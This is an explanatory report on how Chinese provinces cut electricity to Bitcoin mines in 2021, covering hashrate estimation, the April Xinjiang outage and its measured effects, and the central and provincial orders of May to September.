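# How Chinese provinces cut power to Bitcoin mines in 2021

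## Bitcoin mining and how Chinese mines got their electricity

In May and June 2021, Chinese authorities shut down most of the country's Bitcoin mining industry, then the largest in the world, mainly by cutting off its electricity. Governments in Inner Mongolia, Xinjiang, Qinghai, Yunnan and Sichuan issued the orders, some to grid companies and others to local officials, managers of industrial parks or small power stations. How quickly an order could take effect depended on where a mine bought its power. Outsiders can track the effect unusually easily because they can estimate the whole network's computing from Bitcoin's public records.

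### Guesses, hashrate and difficulty

Bitcoin is a digital currency without a central bank. A public ledger, the blockchain, records its transactions and grows by one block about every ten minutes. Miners compete to add the next block, and the winner collects newly issued bitcoins. The network issued about 900 bitcoins a day in 2021, according to Caixin's *The Fall of China’s Last Bitcoin Mining Haven* (2021). At the late July price that year, they were worth about $35 million.

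Miners compete by guessing. A mining machine adds an arbitrary number to the data of a proposed block and runs the result through a hash function, a formula whose output is effectively a random number between 0 and 2^256 − 1. If the output is below a threshold called the target, the block is valid. If not, the machine changes the arbitrary number and tries again. There is no known shortcut, so a miner's chance of winning depends only on how many guesses it makes compared with everyone else. Miners therefore buy machines built only to make these guesses and house them by the thousand in mining farms.

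The hashrate is the number of guesses that all these machines make together each second. The usual unit is the exahash per second (EH/s), a billion billion guesses. Cook (2026), in *Bitcoin mining difficulty*, puts the current figure at around 1,000 EH/s. In early 2022 it was only about 200 EH/s, by the account of Laroche, in *What Is Bitcoin’s Hashrate and How Is Bitcoin's Hashrate Calculated?*

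Nobody can read the hashrate off a meter, since miners do not report what they run. Outsiders infer it from how quickly blocks appear and how hard each block was to find. The second quantity is the difficulty, which the Bitcoin Wiki's *Difficulty* defines as the highest permitted target divided by the current one. At difficulty 1 a block takes about 2^32 guesses on average, or 4.3 billion. At difficulty D it takes D times as many. If blocks arrive every T seconds on average, the hashrate H is

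H = D × 2^32 / T

If blocks are exactly ten minutes apart, T is 600 and 2^32 / 600 is about 7.16 million. A difficulty of one trillion then corresponds to about 7.16 EH/s, and 20 trillion to about 143 EH/s.

The Bitcoin software resets the difficulty every 2,016 blocks, which take two weeks at ten minutes each. The difficulty falls in proportion if the last 2,016 blocks took longer than two weeks, and rises if they took less. Suppose that half of all machines lose power just after a reset at 20 trillion. Blocks now arrive every twenty minutes, and the formula with T = 1,200 gives 71.6 EH/s. The difficulty halves only at the next reset, which comes after four weeks instead of two, so anyone watching the difficulty alone would learn of the power cut four weeks late. Cook's chart shows such a lag in mid-2021, when the hashrate dropped suddenly and the difficulty fell later.

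Block times also vary by luck. In a day with 144 expected blocks, chance typically moves the count by about 12, or 8%, in either direction, and the hashrate estimate moves with it. Laroche gives an example from February 2022, when the raw estimate rose from 147 EH/s on the 4th to almost 250 EH/s a week later. Estimates from shorter windows vary more. In *What is the Bitcoin Network's Real Hashrate?*, Lopp calculated the hashrate at one moment and got 4,470 EH/s from the latest block alone, 332 EH/s from the last hundred blocks and 342 EH/s from the last thousand.

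Most charts therefore show a seven-day average, which reduces the typical error to about 3% but spreads a sudden cut across a week. Public data can show that a large share of the network went offline in a given week, but they are much weaker evidence that it happened on the day of a particular order.

### Where the machines were

The blockchain gives the total computing power of the world's Bitcoin mines but not their locations. For locations, researchers and journalists mostly rely on the Cambridge mining map, a set of monthly estimates from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance (CCAF), a research centre at the University of Cambridge's business school.

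The map depends on mining pools, which let many miners combine their machines and share the rewards. A miner's equipment connects to the pool's servers, so the pool can see its hashrate and internet address. Each participating pool sends Cambridge a breakdown of its hashrate by country, and in some cases by province, without the addresses. Cambridge merges the breakdowns and assumes that the rest of the network is distributed the same way. Rauchs (2021), in *New data reveals timeline of China’s bitcoin mining exodus*, named the four source pools as BTC.com, Poolin, ViaBTC and Foundry and put their combined share at about 37% of the world's hashrate. The CCAF's *Methodology* breaks the figures down by period, with three pools covering 37% until April 2020, three covering 32% from then until January 2021, and four covering 35% from February to April 2021.

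A third would be a large enough sample if it were random, but this one was not. Pools formerly headquartered in China dominated it, so the map may overrepresent Chinese miners. Some miners also hid their location behind virtual private networks. In one pool's data this inflated the coastal province of Zhejiang so visibly that the Cambridge team redistributed Zhejiang's hashrate proportionally among the other Chinese provinces. CCAF argues that hidden locations normally distort the data only moderately, because routing traffic through a distant server slows the connection and costs the miner money, but it makes an exception for sudden shocks that change what miners fear. A national crackdown is such a shock, so the figures up to April 2021 are more reliable than those for the months after the orders. The national shares are probably more reliable than the provincial ones.

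On these estimates, China's share of the world's hashrate fell from 75.5% in September 2019 to 46% in April 2021, while the United States' share rose from 4.1% to 16.8% and Kazakhstan's from 1.4% to 8.2%. Other evidence also puts China's share near half. Liu Fei, who ran the mining business of the Chinese wallet company Bixin, told an industry event in April 2021 that it was probably already below 50%, according to The Block's *Why China's bitcoin mining dominance is fading* (2021). *Explaining Sustained Blockchain Decentralization with Quasi-Experiments* (2025), an academic paper, found 51% by its own measure of Bitcoin's exposure to the Chinese ban, compared with a peak of 44% in the version of the map it used.

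China's share of Bitcoin mining had fallen by well over a third before the orders of May and June. Inner Mongolia had begun closing its mines by then, but the miners The Block interviewed mainly blamed a chip shortage and a change in who was buying machines. Manufacturers could make only a limited number of new machines, and investors in North America and Europe had ordered most of them in advance. Liu said Bitmain, a leading Chinese maker, was taking orders for 60,000 to 80,000 machines a month, all from overseas. Because the global total was growing, China's share could fall without Chinese farms switching off.

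Many Bitcoin miners in China moved their machines seasonally to get cheap electricity. In the wet season, from roughly May to October, hydropower stations in Sichuan and Yunnan produce more than the region can use. Jiang Zhuoer, founder of the mining service BTC.TOP, told the South China Morning Post (*Sichuan takes lenient stance on bitcoin mining amid national crackdown*) that generation triples in those months, while electricity use for air conditioning rises by only 30%. Prices in Sichuan could fall to one US cent per kilowatt-hour, according to TechNode's *Markets not floods will drown bitcoin miners* (2020). When the rivers dropped in autumn, many miners trucked their equipment north to Xinjiang or Inner Mongolia, where most of the power comes from coal and costs about the same all year.

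Miners had talked about this migration for years, and the 2021 release of the Cambridge data was the first to measure it. At the start of the 2020 wet season, Xinjiang had 55.1% of China's hashrate and Sichuan 14.9%. At the height of the season, Sichuan had 61.1% and Xinjiang's share had fallen as low as 9.6%. Xinjiang's loss of 45.5 percentage points was about the same as Sichuan's gain of 46.2, as one would expect if mostly the same machines had moved from one to the other. The regional shares were closer over a whole year. *Ethereum Emissions* (2021), which used the Cambridge data for July 2020 to July 2021, gives Sichuan and Yunnan together 42% of Chinese mining, Xinjiang 36% and everywhere else 21%.

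Yunnan had a smaller share of mining than Sichuan, its neighbour in the south-west, with 5.4% of the world's hashrate in April 2020, according to The Block's *Chinese hydropower hub reveals 'blockchain computing' plan* (2021). The same article repeats an estimate that Sichuan's farms supplied half of the network's hashrate. That looks somewhat high beside the Cambridge figures. Even with China at 75.5% of the world's hashrate, as it was in 2019, Sichuan's 61.1% share of the Chinese total comes to 46% of the network.

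The yearly move took weeks, according to The Block, because miners had to unplug their machines, truck them across several provinces and power them up again. The machines earned nothing in the meantime. In 2021 the bull market made this downtime so expensive that some farm owners in Sichuan doubted whether their customers would come. At least some machines still made the trip. A Caixin photograph shows a woman in Sichuan's Heishui county carrying parts of mining machines sent from Xinjiang on 2 May. The orders of May and June therefore fell in the middle of the move. Some of the hashrate that went missing in those weeks may have belonged to machines in transit, and a machine that had just left Xinjiang could lose its power a second time in Sichuan.

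### Grid contracts, industrial parks and direct supply

Miners put up with remote valleys and moving every year because electricity was most of their cost. In Caixin's *Electric Company in Sichuan Denies Ban on Bitcoin Mining* (2017), an operator in Danba, a mountain county in western Sichuan, said that producing one bitcoin in China cost about 20,000 yuan, of which 15,000 went on power. Labour added little to the cost; the farm in Heishui that Caixin visited in 2021 had 80 employees for 80,000 machines.

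Mining farms ordinarily got their power through a contract with a grid company, which has a monopoly on the lines in its area. China has three large grid companies, all state-owned, according to Chambers' *Power Generation, Transmission and Distribution 2026* (2026). State Grid covers most of the country, including Sichuan, Xinjiang and Qinghai. China Southern Power Grid covers Yunnan and four other provinces. Like State Grid, it is administered directly by the central government, which China Daily's *China Southern Power Grid (CSG)* (2019) confirms for China Southern. In Inner Mongolia, State Grid runs only the east, which accounts for about 20% of the region's electricity consumption, and a separate company, Inner Mongolia Power Group, runs the west, according to Zhang and Zhang's *Large-scale clean energy bases in Inner Mongolia in China* (2024). The state-owned group has its headquarters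 in Hohhot, the regional capital, according to China Services Info's *Neighborhood's good for exports* (2017).

A grid company meters a mine that buys power from it and can disconnect the mine within minutes, but the meter doesn't show what the electricity is used for. Mining farms and data centres both draw a heavy, steady load day and night. Some owners in Inner Mongolia used this similarity to register their farms as data centres, which got them cheaper power and discounts on tax and land. Somebody therefore had to identify the miners among a grid company's customers before the company could cut them off.

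In Sichuan, a mining farm could also operate in an approved industrial park, which the province had set up so that heavy users would consume surplus hydropower. The electricity still came over the state's lines, but the owner applied to the government, registered the site and paid a premium for a secure supply, according to The Block's *Sichuan orders state power grid to cut supply for 26 bitcoin*. These were the easiest mines in China to shut down because the grid company could cut their power and officials already had a list of names and addresses.

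Under direct supply, a small hydropower station sold its output straight to a mining farm, often one right beside it, bypassing the grid company and the public network. Both sides gained because neither State Grid nor the local government took a share of the price, as The Block's *Here's what Yunnan is actually doing with bitcoin mining* explains. The practice was common in Sichuan and Yunnan. TechNode called it plainly illegal, while The Block called it a grey area. Enforcement was soft. Ya'an, a city in Sichuan, invited companies that were illegally drawing power from stations to apply for a proper grid connection.

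Events in Danba county show how little a grid company could do to stop power stations from supplying mines directly. In November 2017, State Grid's branch in the county sent local generators a notice that called Bitcoin mining illegal and told them to stop supplying it. Nine small hydropower stations were connected to the branch's network, and six of them were powering mines. The stations had agreed to serve residents first, and the county was running short of power in winter, when the water was low. The branch knew about these stations because they were supposed to deliver to its network, a clue it would not have had about a station without a grid connection. It also had no way to cut off the mines itself, because a station disconnected from the network would have kept supplying the mines next door. After the notice leaked and alarmed the industry, an executive at the company backed away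 from it. "We are a company", the executive told Caixin, with no power to determine whether mining was legitimate. Stopping a mine on direct supply required a government that was willing to give orders to the station's owner or send inspectors.

Outsiders cannot easily tell which government that would be. China is a unitary state, so local governments get their powers from the central government. Below the national government are 31 province-level governments (Inner Mongolia and Xinjiang are "autonomous regions" of this rank), then 333 prefectures and cities, about 2,800 counties and more than 40,000 townships. Each level appoints the leaders of the one below, but those leaders have a good deal of freedom in economic policy, as Noema's *What The West Misunderstands About Power In China* explains. Provinces interpret central directives and adapt them to local conditions, according to Asia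 Society's *Decoding Chinese Politics*. Government departments answer both to the department one level up and to the government of their own area. *Local Governance in China* describes this arrangement for environmental bureaus, and it also applies to the energy bureaus and the Development and Reform Commissions, which issued many of the orders on mining. The commissions are economic planning agencies with a national head office (the NDRC) and branches at provincial and lower levels. A county energy official could therefore have a superior in the prefecture who wanted the mines closed and a county government that had welcomed their business.

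## The April 2021 power outage in Xinjiang

Two months before the June order against Bitcoin mining in Xinjiang, an accident in the coal industry led to a power cut that shut down most of the region's Bitcoin mines for about a week. The outage was sudden, short and mostly limited to one region, so it is easier to measure than the deliberate shutdowns that followed.

### The flood and the safety inspections

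At about 6:10 pm on 10 April 2021, water flooded the Fengyuan coal mine in Hutubi County, northern Xinjiang. According to the German broadcaster DW, 29 people were working there and eight got out. China Labour Bulletin reported that the other 21 were still underground five days later, without power or any means of communication. Press reports later linked coal accidents like this one to the national ban on Bitcoin mining.

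The flood at the Xinjiang coal mine followed two other recent coal mine accidents, in Shanxi and Guizhou. On the Monday after the flood, the Ministry of Emergency Management urged all coal-producing provinces to check for hazards, according to China Daily's *China urges investigation into Xinjiang coal mine accident*. The local government in Xinjiang announced extensive inspections on 15 April, and Bitcoin mines began losing power the next day, according to Scharnowski and Shi's *Bitcoin blackout* (2026), the most detailed study of the outage.

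Accounts differ on how a coal mine inspection led to a power cut. The Block's *China coal mine accidents may be behind bitcoin's hash rate drop* (2021) reports that coal power stations began inspecting themselves and cut off the big data centres they supplied. Tully (2021), in *How much Bitcoin comes from dirty coal?*, wrote that the authorities halted coal production, which stopped deliveries to power plants. A mine operator quoted in CoinDesk's *How Accidents in Chinese Coal Mines Are Affecting Bitcoin Mining* blamed a massive explosion under the plants, which the other reports do not mention. The Block's version fits the timing best, since power stations usually keep some coal in stock and a halt in deliveries would not affect their output immediately. It also explains why nobody had to identify which data centres were mining Bitcoin, since the stations cut off large customers regardless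 of what they were computing.

The effect was immediate. *The Week On-chain (Week 16, 2021)*, a newsletter from the blockchain analysis company Glassnode, dates the start of the decline to late on 15 April. If that is universal time, it was already the morning of the 16th in China. The same day, a mine owner who goes by 37 Degrees wrote that Xinjiang's big data centres had "basically all been shut down" and that he expected them back in about a week.

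### A 24% fall in hashrate

Scharnowski and Shi estimated the hashrate in three-hour windows. It averaged about 170 EH/s in each of the two weeks before the outage and 130 EH/s from 16 to 22 April, a fall of 24%. The difficulty changed on 15 April and not again until 1 May, so it was constant throughout the outage.

As a check, Scharnowski and Shi converted the lost hashrate into electricity. Mining machines of the time made roughly 20 trillion guesses per second for each kilowatt they drew, so 40 EH/s corresponds to 2,000 megawatts, about what one very large coal power station or several smaller ones can supply. The Wujiaqu station in Xinjiang, for example, has a capacity of 3,640 megawatts. They did not know which stations had stopped, so the calculation shows only that the estimate is plausible.

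If the hashrate falls by 24% and the difficulty stays the same, the average time between blocks should rise from 10 minutes to 10 / 0.76, or 13.2 minutes. Scharnowski and Shi report 16.4 minutes. Their figure is higher because they calculated a mean block time for each hour and then averaged the hours, so a slow hour with two blocks counts as much as a fast hour with nine. The same method gave 11.7 minutes for the first full week of April, when the network was running normally. If blocks arrive at random, dividing 60 minutes by the number of blocks in each hour and averaging the results gives about 12.5 minutes at full hashrate and 17 minutes after a 24% fall. The reported figures are therefore consistent with true averages of about 10 and 13.2 minutes.

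This affects one of the paper's main results. Bitcoin users commonly wait for six blocks before treating a payment as final, and Scharnowski and Shi estimated that this wait was 38 minutes longer during the outage. They compared their figure of 16.4 minutes per block with the long-term average of ten. With 13.2 minutes per block, the extra wait is about 19 minutes.

### Why early estimates were higher

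Estimates made during the outage were much larger. Glassnode reported that the hash rate fell from 203 to 114 EH/s, or 43.8%. Alex de Vries, an economist who tracks Bitcoin's energy use, put the drop at around 35%, and Tully reported that the blackout had halted at least a third of the network. Elon Musk was still using the 35% figure in a tweet of 16 May, which Fortune (2021) reproduced.

Daily estimates typically vary by 8% or so through luck, which can account for most of the difference. If the true hashrate fell from 170 to 130 EH/s, a typical lucky day before the cut would give an estimate of 184 and a typical unlucky day afterwards would give 118, an apparent fall of 36%. Comparing the highest reading before an outage with the lowest one during it tends to select such days. Glassnode's starting point of 203 EH/s was about a fifth above the average that Scharnowski and Shi found for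 those weeks. At its peak, Glassnode's average time between blocks exceeded 1,300 seconds, which taken literally would mean that over half the network had gone offline.

Glassnode warned its readers about this problem and added on 20 April that miners familiar with the incident put the loss at 20% to 25%.

An earlier academic study, Stinner and Tyrell's *Proof-of-work consensus under exogenous distress* (2022), also gives high figures for the fall in hash rate, 32% in one part of the paper and 34% in another. But Stinner and Tyrell also counted about 800 blocks in the worst week. A week of ten-minute blocks would have produced 1,008, and a 32% fall lasting the whole week would have left only about 685. Their weeks may not line up exactly with the outage, but the count fits a loss nearer a quarter than a third.

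Figures from mining pools depend much less on luck. On 16 April the top seven pools had lost an average of 16.5% of their hashrate, according to CoinDesk. Bitcoin Magazine's *Bitcoin Mining Hash Rate Drops As Blackouts Instituted In China* lists 24-hour falls of 18.9% at BTC.com, 20% at Binance Pool, 24.5% at Antpool and 33% at Poolin. Poolin presumably had more customers in the affected area, so its figure alone would overstate the damage to the network. These early numbers could also be too low, because a 24-hour average taken on the first day includes hours when the power was still on.

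The 24% fall is an average over a week in which power had started to return by the last day, so the hashrate may briefly have been somewhat lower. Chance also affects the weekly figure by roughly four percentage points, so a fall of 20% to 28% would fit the block data reasonably well.

### How much of Xinjiang went dark

Scharnowski and Shi compare their 24% drop in global hashrate with the Cambridge mining map, which put Xinjiang's share at about 25% at the time. If both figures are right, 96% of Xinjiang's mining stopped. Scharnowski and Shi conclude that the region's mines must have been close together. Tully goes further, writing that almost all of them got their power from Hutubi and three neighbouring counties.

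The close match between the 24% drop in the network's hashrate and Xinjiang's 25% share probably overstates how much of Xinjiang's mining stopped. The Cambridge figures are monthly averages, so the outage lowered Xinjiang's share for April. If Xinjiang still averaged 25% in a month when the network lost 24% of its hashrate for a week, Xinjiang's normal share must have been about 30%, which would mean that around 80% of its mining shut down.

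Mustafa Yilham, who ran the overseas business of the wallet company Bixin, also guessed that 80% of Xinjiang's mines had shut, according to The Block's *Bitcoin's hash rate set to regain loss as Xinjiang miners gradually resume* (2021). He believed the loss was 20% to 25% of the network, which implies that Xinjiang normally had 25% to 31% of it. This is weak confirmation, because Yilham assumed the 80%. He also thought over 80% of Chinese mining was in Xinjiang at that point in the dry season, whereas the Cambridge figures imply a little over half. Some of the lost hashrate may have come from elsewhere, since power stations near the other two coal accidents were also carrying out inspections.

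It seems safe to say that most of Xinjiang's mines lost power and that some kept running. It is less certain that the mines that lost power were near each other or the flooded coal mine. Operators told The Block that the inspections were ending region by region across a vast territory. If inspectors shut down power stations in many places, mines far apart could have lost power at the same time.

### Slower payments and higher fees

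Scharnowski and Shi also studied how the outage affected Bitcoin users. Because the wider cryptocurrency market was turbulent that week, they compared Bitcoin with Ada, the currency of the Cardano network. Cardano uses a lottery to choose who adds the next block, weighted by the coins that participants have put up as a deposit. This takes very little electricity, so a power cut in Xinjiang should not affect it directly.

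They used a method called difference-in-differences, with hourly data from the week before the outage and the week of the outage:

Y = α + β₁ Bitcoin + β₂ Blackout + β₃ (Bitcoin × Blackout) + ε

Y is an outcome such as fees. "Bitcoin" is 1 for Bitcoin and 0 for Ada, and "Blackout" is 1 during the outage and 0 before it. β₂ is therefore the change in Ada, and β₃ is how much more Bitcoin changed than Ada. To put the two currencies on one scale, Scharnowski and Shi expressed each outcome in standard deviations, a measure of its normal hour-to-hour variation, using data from 2 to 8 April. The method works only if the two currencies would have moved alike without the outage, as they did in the two weeks before it.

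The averages in the paper show the pattern without the regression:

| Hourly average | Bitcoin, 2–8 April | Bitcoin, 16–22 April | Ada, 2–8 April | Ada, 16–22 April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transactions | 12,230 | 10,350 | 1,490 | 1,790 |
| Total fees | $222,000 | $555,000 | $390 | $500 |
| Fees per $10,000 sent | $0.69 | $1.59 | $0.03 | $0.02 |
| Price volatility (hundredths of a percent) | 6.3 | 11.5 | 11.5 | 20.8 |

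In the regression, the number of Bitcoin transactions fell by 0.79 standard deviations relative to Ada. The backlog of unconfirmed transactions grew from about 60,000 to 218,000 by the end of the outage. Since each block has limited space, users in a hurry outbid each other for it, and fees relative to the amounts sent rose by about 127%. The increase was steepest among the highest relative fees. The top tenth of transactions in a typical block had paid at least 11% of the amount sent, and during the outage the top tenth paid at least 24%. The total value sent also fell relative to Ada, but mainly because Ada's rose, and the effect disappeared when Scharnowski and Shi compared Bitcoin with a basket of four currencies instead.

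Stinner and Tyrell found that fees rose about fourfold. They seem to have compared fees during the outage with fees over a much longer period, and fees were already historically high in early April.

The higher fees made up for part of what miners lost. The value of new coins paid to miners fell from $398 million in the week before the outage to $280 million during it, because there were fewer blocks and the price of bitcoin was falling. Scharnowski and Shi attribute an extra $44 million in fees to the outage, which leaves miners as a group $74 million worse off. Miners outside the affected area gained, because their chance of finding a block had not changed and each block paid more in fees.

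The results for trading are less convincing. Bitcoin's volatility rose by 1.08 standard deviations more than Ada's. The gap between buying and selling prices widened on the exchanges Kraken and Huobi, but there was no significant effect on Binance or Coinbase. Price differences between exchanges grew for both currencies, mostly by similar amounts, and Bitcoin's price did not fall significantly more than Ada's. Bitcoin had just reached a record price ahead of Coinbase's stock market listing, and on Sunday 18 April a sell-off forced traders who had borrowed heavily to close their positions. Glassnode thought the lost hashrate was unlikely to have been the main cause of the sell-off, which came after the hashrate fell. Comparing Bitcoin with Ada can control for trouble across the whole market, but not for trouble specific to Bitcoin.

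An earlier drop in hashrate supports this doubt. In October 2020, quarantine rules in Xinjiang delayed mining machines on their seasonal move north, and the network lost about a third of its hashrate by Stinner and Tyrell's estimate. Block times and fees rose about as much as in April 2021, but Bitcoin's price was rising, and the gap between buying and selling prices did not widen significantly compared with other currencies. The missing machines probably caused the effect on payments, since it appeared both times, but the effect on trading may have also depended on a falling price.

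### How quickly the machines came back

A mining machine loses no unfinished work in a power cut, so it can resume mining as soon as the electricity returns. Owners also had good reason to restart quickly, because machines with a fifth of the network's computing power would normally earn about 180 bitcoins a day, worth around $10 million at that week's prices.

On Thursday 22 April, operators told The Block that some of their sites in Xinjiang had regained power that day and others were still without it. Among most pools, hashrate was down an average of 13% from its level before 16 April, compared with around 20% on Wednesday. Thomas Heller, a former director of the mining pool F2Pool, said farms were gradually turning their machines back on. In the week after the outage, the hashrate was no longer statistically distinguishable from its level in the week before the outage.

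Glassnode had reported several days earlier, before these operators had their power back, that Bitcoin's estimated hash rate had recovered 33% from its low. Some sites may have restarted early, but much of that rebound was probably due to miners finding blocks at a more typical rate after an unlucky stretch.

The effects on users lasted longer. The transaction backlog took several days to clear, and Bitcoin's relative fees did not return close to normal until about 27 April. Mining difficulty did not fall until 1 May, almost 16 days after the previous reset. By then the machines were already running again, so blocks arrived faster than usual for a while.

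Stinner and Tyrell date the whole April disruption from the 16th to the 26th. They found that the October 2020 disruption, when many of the machines were stuck in transit, lasted more than five weeks.

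## The central government's orders of May and September 2021

The central government began the deliberate national shutdown of Bitcoin mines in May 2021, a month after the accidental April outage, with a few words in a statement on financial policy. It did not publish detailed rules for closing the mines until September, when most of the large ones had already lost power.

### One clause on 21 May

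On Friday 21 May 2021, Vice-Premier Liu He chaired the 51st meeting of the Financial Stability and Development Committee, part of the State Council, China's cabinet. According to the government's English summary, *Vice-premier calls on preventing financial risks* (2021), those present discussed the money supply, help for small businesses, rural development, bank reform, the stock, debt and currency markets, imported inflation and the exchange rate. The summary mentions Bitcoin once, at the end of a sentence about financial risk, in which they called for efforts to "combat mining and trading of bitcoin".

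The original Chinese is only slightly longer, adding that the risks individuals take must not spread to society. *聊聊金融科技的 2021（六）* (权, 廖 and colleagues, 2021), a year-end review by the law firm Han Kun, gives the wording. The committee set no deadline, put no agency in charge and did not mention electricity. *Chinese Regulators Reaffirm Stance to Maintain Financial Policy Continuity* (Guo, 2021) opened with the promise of no sudden turns in policy and put Bitcoin under "What else is worth attention".

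The clause was still a real change. The State Council had never targeted mining companies before, according to the South China Morning Post's *China to crack down on mining of cryptocurrencies*. Three financial industry associations had warned the public about virtual currencies three days earlier, but their warning was about speculative trading.

The central bank soon turned the part about trading into instructions for particular companies. In June it summoned several large banks and the payment company Alipay, citing the committee's meeting, according to the People's Bank of China's *The PBC had a regulatory talk with banks and payment institutions*. Beijing gave no comparable public guidance that summer to mining companies or the officials responsible for them, so provincial and local governments had to decide for themselves whom to order, what to cut off and how fast.

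### Financial risk, energy and coal

The committee's stated reason, financial risk, explains a crackdown on trading better than one on mining. Closing a mine does not stop anyone from buying bitcoins, and it hardly affects the supply, because the network adjusts the difficulty of mining until blocks again arrive every ten minutes. The financial argument against mining is that miners pay for electricity in yuan and receive an asset they can sell abroad, and Chinese officials have long worried that people use virtual currencies to launder money and move it across borders.

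Five days after the meeting, Bloomberg's *What helped spur China’s crypto crackdown?* (2021) gave a different account, citing an unnamed person who had taken part in high-level government meetings. The person said officials had concluded that Bitcoin mines were a key cause of rising coal demand in parts of China. Some producers had responded by reopening idle coal mines without permission, and deadly accidents had increased. The growing use of coal also threatened Xi Jinping's promises that China's carbon emissions would peak by 2030 and reach net zero by 2060.

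Later events support the energy part of this account. When Qinghai closed its mines on 9 June, the provincial industry regulator cited central directives on energy use, pollution and financial stability, according to Caixin's *Qinghai Province Orders Closure of All Cryptocurrency Mines* (2021). The national planning agency issued the September rules and gave energy and emissions as the main reasons. *Inner Mongolia shutters cryptocurrency mining operations* reports that Inner Mongolia had ordered mining companies to suspend work as early as 2019 to meet its energy targets, which makes it less likely that officials added these reasons afterwards. The May text does not mention energy, but this proves little because the committee dealt with finance.

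The evidence about coal mine safety is weaker. A second unnamed source told Bloomberg that a preliminary investigation into the flooded coal mine in Xinjiang had found that the owners restarted it without permission to help meet demand from Bitcoin mines. An investigator can establish an illegal restart more easily than the motive for it, because power stations sell electricity to many customers, and Bloomberg noted that demand was rising anyway as the economy recovered.

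The Bitcoin mines that went offline in April drew about 2,000 megawatts. By a rough calculation, supplying that much power for a year would take a little over 5 million tonnes of good coal, and Xinjiang produced more than 250 million tonnes a year at the time. Bitcoin mining could have tightened a local coal market, but it was a small part of the region's coal demand. If China had 46% of a network drawing 8,500 megawatts, its mines used about 34 billion kilowatt-hours a year, less than half a percent of the country's electricity.

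Given these numbers, Bitcoin mining was probably not a serious obstacle to China's national climate targets. Officials in a few provinces may still have seen it as a serious problem, because mining was concentrated there.

Some people in the industry thought a commercial dispute had also contributed to the ban, according to TechNode's *Corrupt Chinese official case offers clues on the country's crypto mining ban* (2021), which attributes the report to the journalist Colin Wu. In 2017 the city of Fuzhou in Jiangxi province had brought in Genesis Mining, a mining company in Germany, under a $1.69 billion deal for a "supercomputer" centre. From 2018 Genesis fought its local partner, Chuangshiji Technology, over mining equipment worth perhaps $200 million. The dispute may have hurt mining's reputation in Beijing, but no official text connects it to the ban.

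### Why the provinces acted

Under a policy called dual control, Beijing set each province targets for its total energy use and its energy use per unit of economic output. A province that missed them had to explain why to the central government. Closing Bitcoin mines reduced total use immediately and probably helped with the second target too, because mining produced little value for the electricity it used. In the week before the April outage, miners worldwide used about 1.4 billion kilowatt-hours and received new coins worth $398 million, or 1.8 yuan for each kilowatt-hour. China's economy as a whole produced about 13 yuan of output per kilowatt-hour. A province's official output probably included much less than the 1.8 yuan, since many mines only housed machines for owners who lived elsewhere and could sell their coins anywhere. The mines also supported few jobs.

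Local governments had tolerated mining because it brought in revenue, which is also how Bloomberg explains why earlier crackdowns failed. The May statement made tolerance riskier for individual officials. A vice-premier had now called for action against mining, and Beijing was unlikely to punish anyone for closing too many mines, but an official who left them running could later be accused of ignoring the central government. Since the committee had set no deadline, acting early was safest.

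The dates fit this explanation. On 25 May, Inner Mongolia said it planned to discipline officials who helped miners. Authorities in Changji, a prefecture in Xinjiang, told officials at one industrial park to shut down mining by 2 pm on 9 June, according to The Block's *Some bitcoin miners in Xinjiang ordered to shut down* (2021). Sichuan had less reason to hurry because it had surplus hydropower to sell, and it acted later in June.

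Beijing may also have given the provinces more detailed instructions in private. On 26 May the committee's office met representatives of some provinces in Nanjing to discuss how central and local regulators should work together, according to the People's Bank of China's *FSDC Office Holds Meeting to Share Experience*. The topics were financial regulation, the real economy and the prevention of risk, so mining could have come up, but there is no direct evidence that it did. The provinces' different deadlines and methods suggest that any private instructions left them much to decide.

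The best-known case of an official punished over mining is that of Xiao Yi, the Communist Party secretary of Fuzhou when the Genesis deal was made. The party expelled him on 13 November 2021, partly for using his power to bring in and support mining companies against national industrial policy, according to Xinhua's *Former provincial political advisor expelled from CPC, office* (2021). His case shows what an official could risk by supporting miners, but it came too late to explain the orders the five provinces had issued that summer.

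In August 2023 a court in Hangzhou sentenced Xiao to life in prison for bribery and six years for abuse of power (Cao 2023, *Former adviser jailed for bribery*). He had accepted assets worth more than 125 million yuan ($17 million) in return for favours in construction, project development and promotions. Some headlines linked the life sentence to crypto mining, but it was the abuse of power conviction that covered the subsidies, funding and guaranteed electricity he had arranged for virtual-currency companies between 2017 and 2021.

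Even six years was a severe warning to other officials. Xiao was the most senior official punished for supporting mining, according to Shen's *Crypto-mining Chinese official given life in prison for scheme involving bribes* (2023). The mining he concealed used a tenth of Fuzhou's electricity. State television reported that he told a local company to "put up a performance" as a big-data business when other officials inspected it. Shen calls the company Jiumu Group Genesis Technology. It was probably Genesis Mining's former partner, since *chuangshiji* is Chinese for "genesis".

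### The September notice

The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the central bank and nine other national bodies set out the detailed rules on mining in a notice dated 3 September, which the NDRC published on 24 September. The central bank and nine other bodies, including the Supreme People's Court, covered trading in a separate notice dated 15 September.

Under the mining notice, the central government coordinates, each province is responsible for its own territory, and cities and counties carry out the closures. Huang's *China cracking down on cryptocurrency 'mining'* reports that officials had to list each mine in their area with its owner, computing power and electricity consumption, and to look for more by checking unusual electricity use and inspecting large users on site. This was meant to uncover mines registered as data centres, which grid companies had struggled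 to identify.

The agencies banned all new mines. Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021) reports that they also made the ban a criterion for judging how well governments save energy. This formally tied mining to the targets that had already prompted Inner Mongolia to act. Existing mines were to close in an orderly way, with provinces setting a timetable, dealing properly with employment contracts and protecting lenders. In June, Xinjiang and Sichuan had given the mines they disconnected hours or days to shut down.

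The provisions on electricity required grid companies to check new applications for power so that none went to mines. Power stations, particularly small hydropower stations, could no longer supply mines directly, whether before the electricity reached the grid or over a dedicated line. This prohibited the direct supply that State Grid's branch in Danba had been unable to stop in 2017. Existing mines also lost access to the wholesale power market and to all subsidies, tax breaks and financial services, according to China Justice Observer's *China Regulates Virtual Currency "Mining" Activities* (2021).

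Any mine still running had to pay a surcharge of 0.30 yuan per kilowatt-hour, which provinces could raise. Whether that was enough to make a miner stop depends on what a kilowatt-hour earned. At 20 trillion guesses per second for each kilowatt, a typical machine made 7.2 × 10^16 guesses per kilowatt-hour. Each block paid 6.25 bitcoins, so at difficulty D the expected earnings were

bitcoins per kWh = 6.25 × 7.2 × 10^16 / (D × 2^32)

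In late September the difficulty D was about 19 trillion, which gives 0.0000055 bitcoins. At about $43,000 per bitcoin, that was worth 1.5 yuan. Ordinary commercial electricity in Sichuan and Inner Mongolia costs roughly 0.6 to 0.8 yuan per kilowatt-hour. The table adds each surcharge to a price of 0.70 yuan.

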